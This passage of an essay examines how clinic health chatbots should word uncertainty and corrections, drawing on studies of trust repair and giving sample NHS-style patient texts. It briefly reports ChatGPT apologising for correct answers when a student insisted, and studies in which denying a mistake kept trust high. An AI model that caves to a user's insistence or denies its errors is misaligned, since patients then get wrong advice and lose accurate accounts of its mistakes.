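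Those experiments covered facts such as unemployment figures, which people don't have to act on. Still, a range such as "between 10 and 20 in 100 people" at least shows that somebody has measured something, while "we can't be certain" could mean anything from a rounding error to knowing nothing at all.

A range has to be narrow enough to use. Mariya applied conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers designed to contain the right one a chosen share of the time. The sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended, but to do so they had to include between 63% and 89% of all the options on average. Telling a patient with a rash that it could be almost anything on the list is honest, but it gives them no guidance.

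Research on doctors supports this. In a 2018 experiment by Bhise and colleagues, parents read about a doctor who was unsure what was wrong with a child. When the doctor said so outright, parents rated the doctor as less competent and less trustworthy, and were less inclined to follow the advice, than when the doctor named the most likely diagnosis or listed several possibilities. The study was small and used imaginary cases, and the wordings parents preferred may have worked partly by hiding how unsure the doctor was. But naming a possibility also gives a parent something to watch for.

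### A positive test among 1,000 people

Numbers are easier to understand when they count people. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who are ill but also wrongly flags 9% of those who aren't. Many patients would assume that a positive result means they are probably ill. The calculation in percentages isn't much help to them:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092

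Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and the test detects 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 89 of the 990 who are well. So 98 people test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, are ill. A chatbot could write, "Of 98 people with a positive result, about 9 have the disease. A second test can show whether you are one of them."

This example can involve all three reasons for doubt. Nobody can tell from the first test alone which 9 people are ill, so the patient needs to know how likely a positive result is to be right. That likelihood depends on who took the test. If the 1,000 people all had typical symptoms, 100 of them might be ill. The test would then find 90 of them and wrongly flag 81 other people, so a positive result would be right about 53% of the time. The chatbot should ask whether the patient has symptoms before it gives either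 figure. If it read the result from a photograph, it should also ask the patient to check that it read "positive" correctly.

### Writing the statement

These findings suggest a short procedure:

1. Give the advice first, starting with the part that is most certain.
2. State the one doubt that could change what the patient does.
3. Explain what would settle it, such as a fact, a leaflet or a test.
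4. Say when to get help, and from whom.

The second step is to leave out most doubts. A model's answer may be uncertain in many ways that make no difference to the patient, and each extra hedge makes the important one harder to find.

In the missed-tablet text, the firmest advice is not to double up. The doubt that matters is which medicine the patient takes, a fact that the clinic's assistant lacks unless it can read the record. A British clinic could send this:

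> AI message from your clinic: Don't take two tablets to make up for the one you missed. Whether to take it late depends on the medicine, so check the leaflet or reply with the name of the medicine. If you have already taken extra, call 111 now.

This version is about as long as the original with its apology and disclaimer, and every sentence after the label gives the patient something to do. It fits the guidance from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service. The number 111 is the NHS line for urgent advice.

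If the patient replies "amlodipine", the assistant can be more definite:

> AI message from your clinic: For amlodipine, skip the tablet you missed and take the next one at your usual time. Don't take two to catch up. If your leaflet or prescriber says otherwise, follow that. If you have already taken extra, call 111 now.

The advice to skip the tablet matches the NHS page on amlodipine, though a clinic in Singapore would have to change it to match HealthHub's. The patient doesn't need to hear about that disagreement, but the sentence about the leaflet covers anyone whose instructions differ. Repeating the medicine's name gives a patient who actually takes amiloride, another blood-pressure tablet, a chance to notice the assistant's mistake.

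Neither version contains "I'm not sure" or a percentage. "I'm not sure" would be useful if the assistant couldn't read the patient's reply properly, because the doubt would then be about the system and the patient could settle it in one word. For example, the assistant could say, "I'm not sure I read that correctly. Is it amlodipine?"

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from people judging answers to other people's questions. A clinic could compare the new text with the old one by asking patients, after they have read it, what they would do about the late tablet. It could include medicines with different rules for late tablets.

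In an emergency, the fourth step should come first. The chatbot may be unsure whether crushing chest pain is a heart attack, but the patient should call 999 either way.

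## Apologies and corrections by chatbots

Even a carefully hedged answer can be wrong, and the patient then needs a correction. Chatbots often apologise when they correct themselves, but they also apologise when they have made no mistake.

In the missed-tablet text, "I'm sorry, I'm only an AI" is an apology in advance. "I'm sorry, but I can't open your test results" is an apology for being unable to help. It's polite, but the patient mainly needs to know who can open the results. There is an error to repair only when the chatbot apologises after a mistake, as in "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong dose".

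In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted ChatGPT's apologies for errors separately from its statements that it couldn't do something, using 10,536 messages from 36 American undergraduates. Students tended to use ChatGPT more in the week after it had apologised more than usual, and an increase of one standard deviation in apologies went with about 31 more interactions. They tended to use it less after it had more often said that it couldn't do something, and the same increase in those statements went with 12 fewer interactions the next week.

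The figure for apologies is too large to take at face value, since the students averaged only about 290 messages each over up to 13 months. A student in the middle of a long assignment would probably have received more apologies one week and still been working on it the next. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule this out.

ChatGPT may also have apologised for answers that were right. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student from the same group who told ChatGPT, "i said its A, so say that". A patient might insist just as firmly on the wrong dose, so a health chatbot should check whether it made an error before apologising.

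### Taking the blame or passing it on

Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, gave 193 people a simulated stock market with 40 investment choices. A software agent that looked either human-like or machine-like apologised for a mistake by blaming either itself or an outside cause. Trust recovered better when the human-like agent blamed itself and when the machine-like agent blamed an outside cause. This may be because people expect a person to learn from a fault but assume that a program's abilities are fixed.

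In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022) had 37 people shop with five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood a word such as "bow", which can mean a hair bow or an archery bow, and then found the right item. Four of them apologised, in a serious or a joking tone, and either accepted the blame or blamed the engineering team. The fifth only said, "Let's try that again."

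When an assistant had already fixed its mistake, a serious apology that accepted the blame scored 4.26 out of 5 for likeability, compared with 3.81 for no apology. But it wasn't significantly better than no apology for satisfaction, perceived intelligence or willingness to use the assistant again. A serious apology that blamed the engineers did worse than no apology on willingness to use the assistant again (3.24 versus 3.81). The sample was small, though, and a wrong bow is much less serious than a wrong dose.

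The experiment closest to a clinic's situation is *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025), which asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an "AI doctor" about fish oil. Trust averaged 5.35 out of 7 at the start and fell to 3.19 after the AI gave advice that conflicted with what people already knew. After the AI tried to make amends, trust rose to 3.88, regaining about a third of the loss.

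The AI blamed either its own retrieval of inaccurate information or the user for supplying too little. These were the average trust ratings afterwards:

| | Blamed itself | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a human-like appearance | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT window | 3.96 | 3.49 |

This pattern is nearly the opposite of Kim and Song's, because here the machine-like system gained from blaming itself. But the outside cause in Kim and Song's experiment wasn't the user, and people may well resent a plain chatbot that blames them. The two experiments don't support a general rule about blame, and a clinic should give the true cause in any case. If the patient left something out, the chatbot can ask for it without blaming the patient.

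Chen and colleagues also had no group that saw the mistake without an attempted repair, so some of the recovery may have come from seeing a fuller answer or from answering the same trust questions a third time.

### What people want in a correction

In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people compared pairs of chatbot apologies. All of the apologies included the same correction, but some added only "I'm sorry", some explained the mistake and some expressed sympathy. People generally preferred an explanation, including when the chatbot had given the wrong time for a booking, but they had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

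Some people who rejected an explanation thought it sounded like an excuse or contained too much information, and some who rejected sympathy found it grovelling. Every option included an apology, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been just as happy with the correction alone.

An older experiment gives some reason for chatbots to express regret after a mistake. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), trust recovered significantly only when the agent said it was sorry, and recovered more when the agent also explained what had happened.

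Trust in a chatbot may also depend on who corrects its mistakes. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did and 4.76 when the webpage did.

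Belief in the false claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. This doesn't show that the methods work equally well, because the published statistics imply that the analysis included only 102 people, and the margin of error for comparing two groups is more than 0.8 points. Sen and Lee also didn't measure Drew's credibility before the mistake, so they can't show that Drew preserved its credibility by correcting itself. Still, it is sensible to send a correction in the same conversation as the error, because a patient may never visit the webpage.

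### What software can borrow from clinicians

After a medical error, patients generally want an apology and want to know what happened, why, and what the clinic will do to prevent a repeat. In England, healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour after a sufficiently serious incident. They must tell the patient, give a truthful account of the known facts, say what they will look into next, apologise, and follow up in writing. The duty falls on the organisation, so a clinic could hardly avoid it by pointing out that software had sent the message.

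The effect of the apology itself is harder to determine. The University of Michigan's health system began a programme of admitting errors and offering compensation in 2001, and claims against it fell. But claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, and the programme combined apologies with explanations and money. The fall in claims also doesn't show that patients were following their treatment more closely.

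*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that the mistake won't happen again and a request for forgiveness. Software can give the explanation and the offer of repair as well as a person can, provided they are correct.

*AI Apology* (2024) argues that an agent must understand and control its actions to be accountable for them. In *Beyond bullshit*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz doubt that chatbots are the kind of agents that can apologise, since chatbots merely echo what people say. A clinic can avoid this problem by apologising in its own name and giving the patient a responsible person to call. The clinic's apology can be sincere, and someone there can be held to it.

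Promising that a mistake won't happen again is risky unless someone has fixed the cause. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on robots, trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. Earlier work described in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that after three errors, no apology, promise, explanation or denial fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity.

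### Trust the system hasn't earned

An apology doesn't make the chatbot's next answer more accurate. If it restores the patient's trust while the fault remains, the patient could end up worse off than without an apology.

Patients seldom find out whether a chatbot's advice about a tablet was correct, so a correction is valuable feedback on how reliable the chatbot is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each question, they trusted the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Trusting a chatbot less after it corrects itself may therefore be the right response.

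A less informative or less honest response can be more effective at winning trust. In the fish-oil experiment, a warm message that included "I'll always be here with you, supporting and protecting your health" restored slightly more trust than a message with a dose range and links (3.98 versus 3.77). In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a long explanation with a remedy was best at rebuilding trust in a delivery robot, but denying the mistake was best at keeping trust high.

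A clinic should therefore not choose its apology by how much it raises trust. Evidence that the clinic has fixed the problem gives patients a better reason to regain confidence. Sen and Lee cite work on robots in which showing a real improvement raised trust above its original level. For example, if a pharmacist now checks every message about doses, the clinic could tell patients so.

### Whether patients follow the corrected advice

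The main studies measured quite different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Kim and Song | Trust |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Liking, satisfaction, perceived intelligence and stated willingness to use the assistant again |
| Chen and colleagues | Trust and intention to keep using AI health consultations |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Preference between apologies |
| Sen and Lee | Belief in a false claim, and the chatbot's credibility |
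| Ammari and colleagues | Actual use of ChatGPT the following week |

None of these studies measured adherence to medical advice. The closest evidence is about reliance on a robot. In an experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building in a simulated emergency.

As of early December 2026, no study seems to have tested how a chatbot's apology affects whether patients take their medicine correctly. An apology might help if it persuades patients to believe the corrected instructions, but it might also alarm some into stopping a medicine they need.

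A trial would be difficult because researchers can't deliberately text people the wrong dose. They would have to wait for real errors, send every affected patient the full correction, and randomise only whether it included "We are sorry". If one text in 1,000 contained a dosing error and the trial needed 8,460 patients, as the smaller refill trial would, the researchers would have to monitor about 8.5 million texts.

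### Correcting a wrong interval between doses

Suppose a British clinic's AI assistant texts an adult at 8 am that they can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every 2 hours. The usual minimum gap is 4 hours, with no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. A patient who followed the text from 8 am would reach that limit at 2 pm and pass it at 4 pm. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver even if the person feels well at first, so the clinic has to act quickly. A pharmacist should check this correction before it goes out:

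> This is a correction from Riverside Clinic. Our AI assistant's 8 am text wrongly gave the gap between paracetamol doses as 2 hours. Leave at least 4 hours between doses, and take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. If you have already taken doses less than 4 hours apart, take no more and call 111 now, even if you feel well. For anything else, call our pharmacist, Asha Patel, on 01632 960142. We are sorry for our mistake.

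The error comes first because the patient now has two contradictory texts and must know which one to ignore. A locked phone may also show only the opening words, and "We are very sorry to inform you" would waste that space. Naming the AI assistant gives the patient a reason to be careful with its other messages, and "our mistake" keeps the responsibility with the clinic.

The new instructions follow immediately, so the wrong number isn't the last one the patient reads. They include the daily limit because a 4-hour gap alone would allow six doses, or 12 tablets, in 24 hours. The correction then gives separate instructions for patients who have already taken doses too close together.

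The telephone numbers come next because some patients will need help that a text can't give. Patients are asked to call rather than reply because a reply might go back to the assistant that made the mistake. Those who may have taken too much can call 111, and those with other questions can call the pharmacist.

The apology comes last because nobody's safety depends on it, and a patient who stops reading early will still have the instructions. The clinic owes the patient an apology for its mistake, whatever effect the apology has on trust.

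The message leaves out the cause. People often like an explanation, but the clinic may not know the cause within the hour, and a language model asked to explain its own error could invent a plausible answer. The clinic can explain after someone has investigated. Meanwhile, it should find everyone else who received the wrong interval and phone anyone who doesn't confirm reading the correction.
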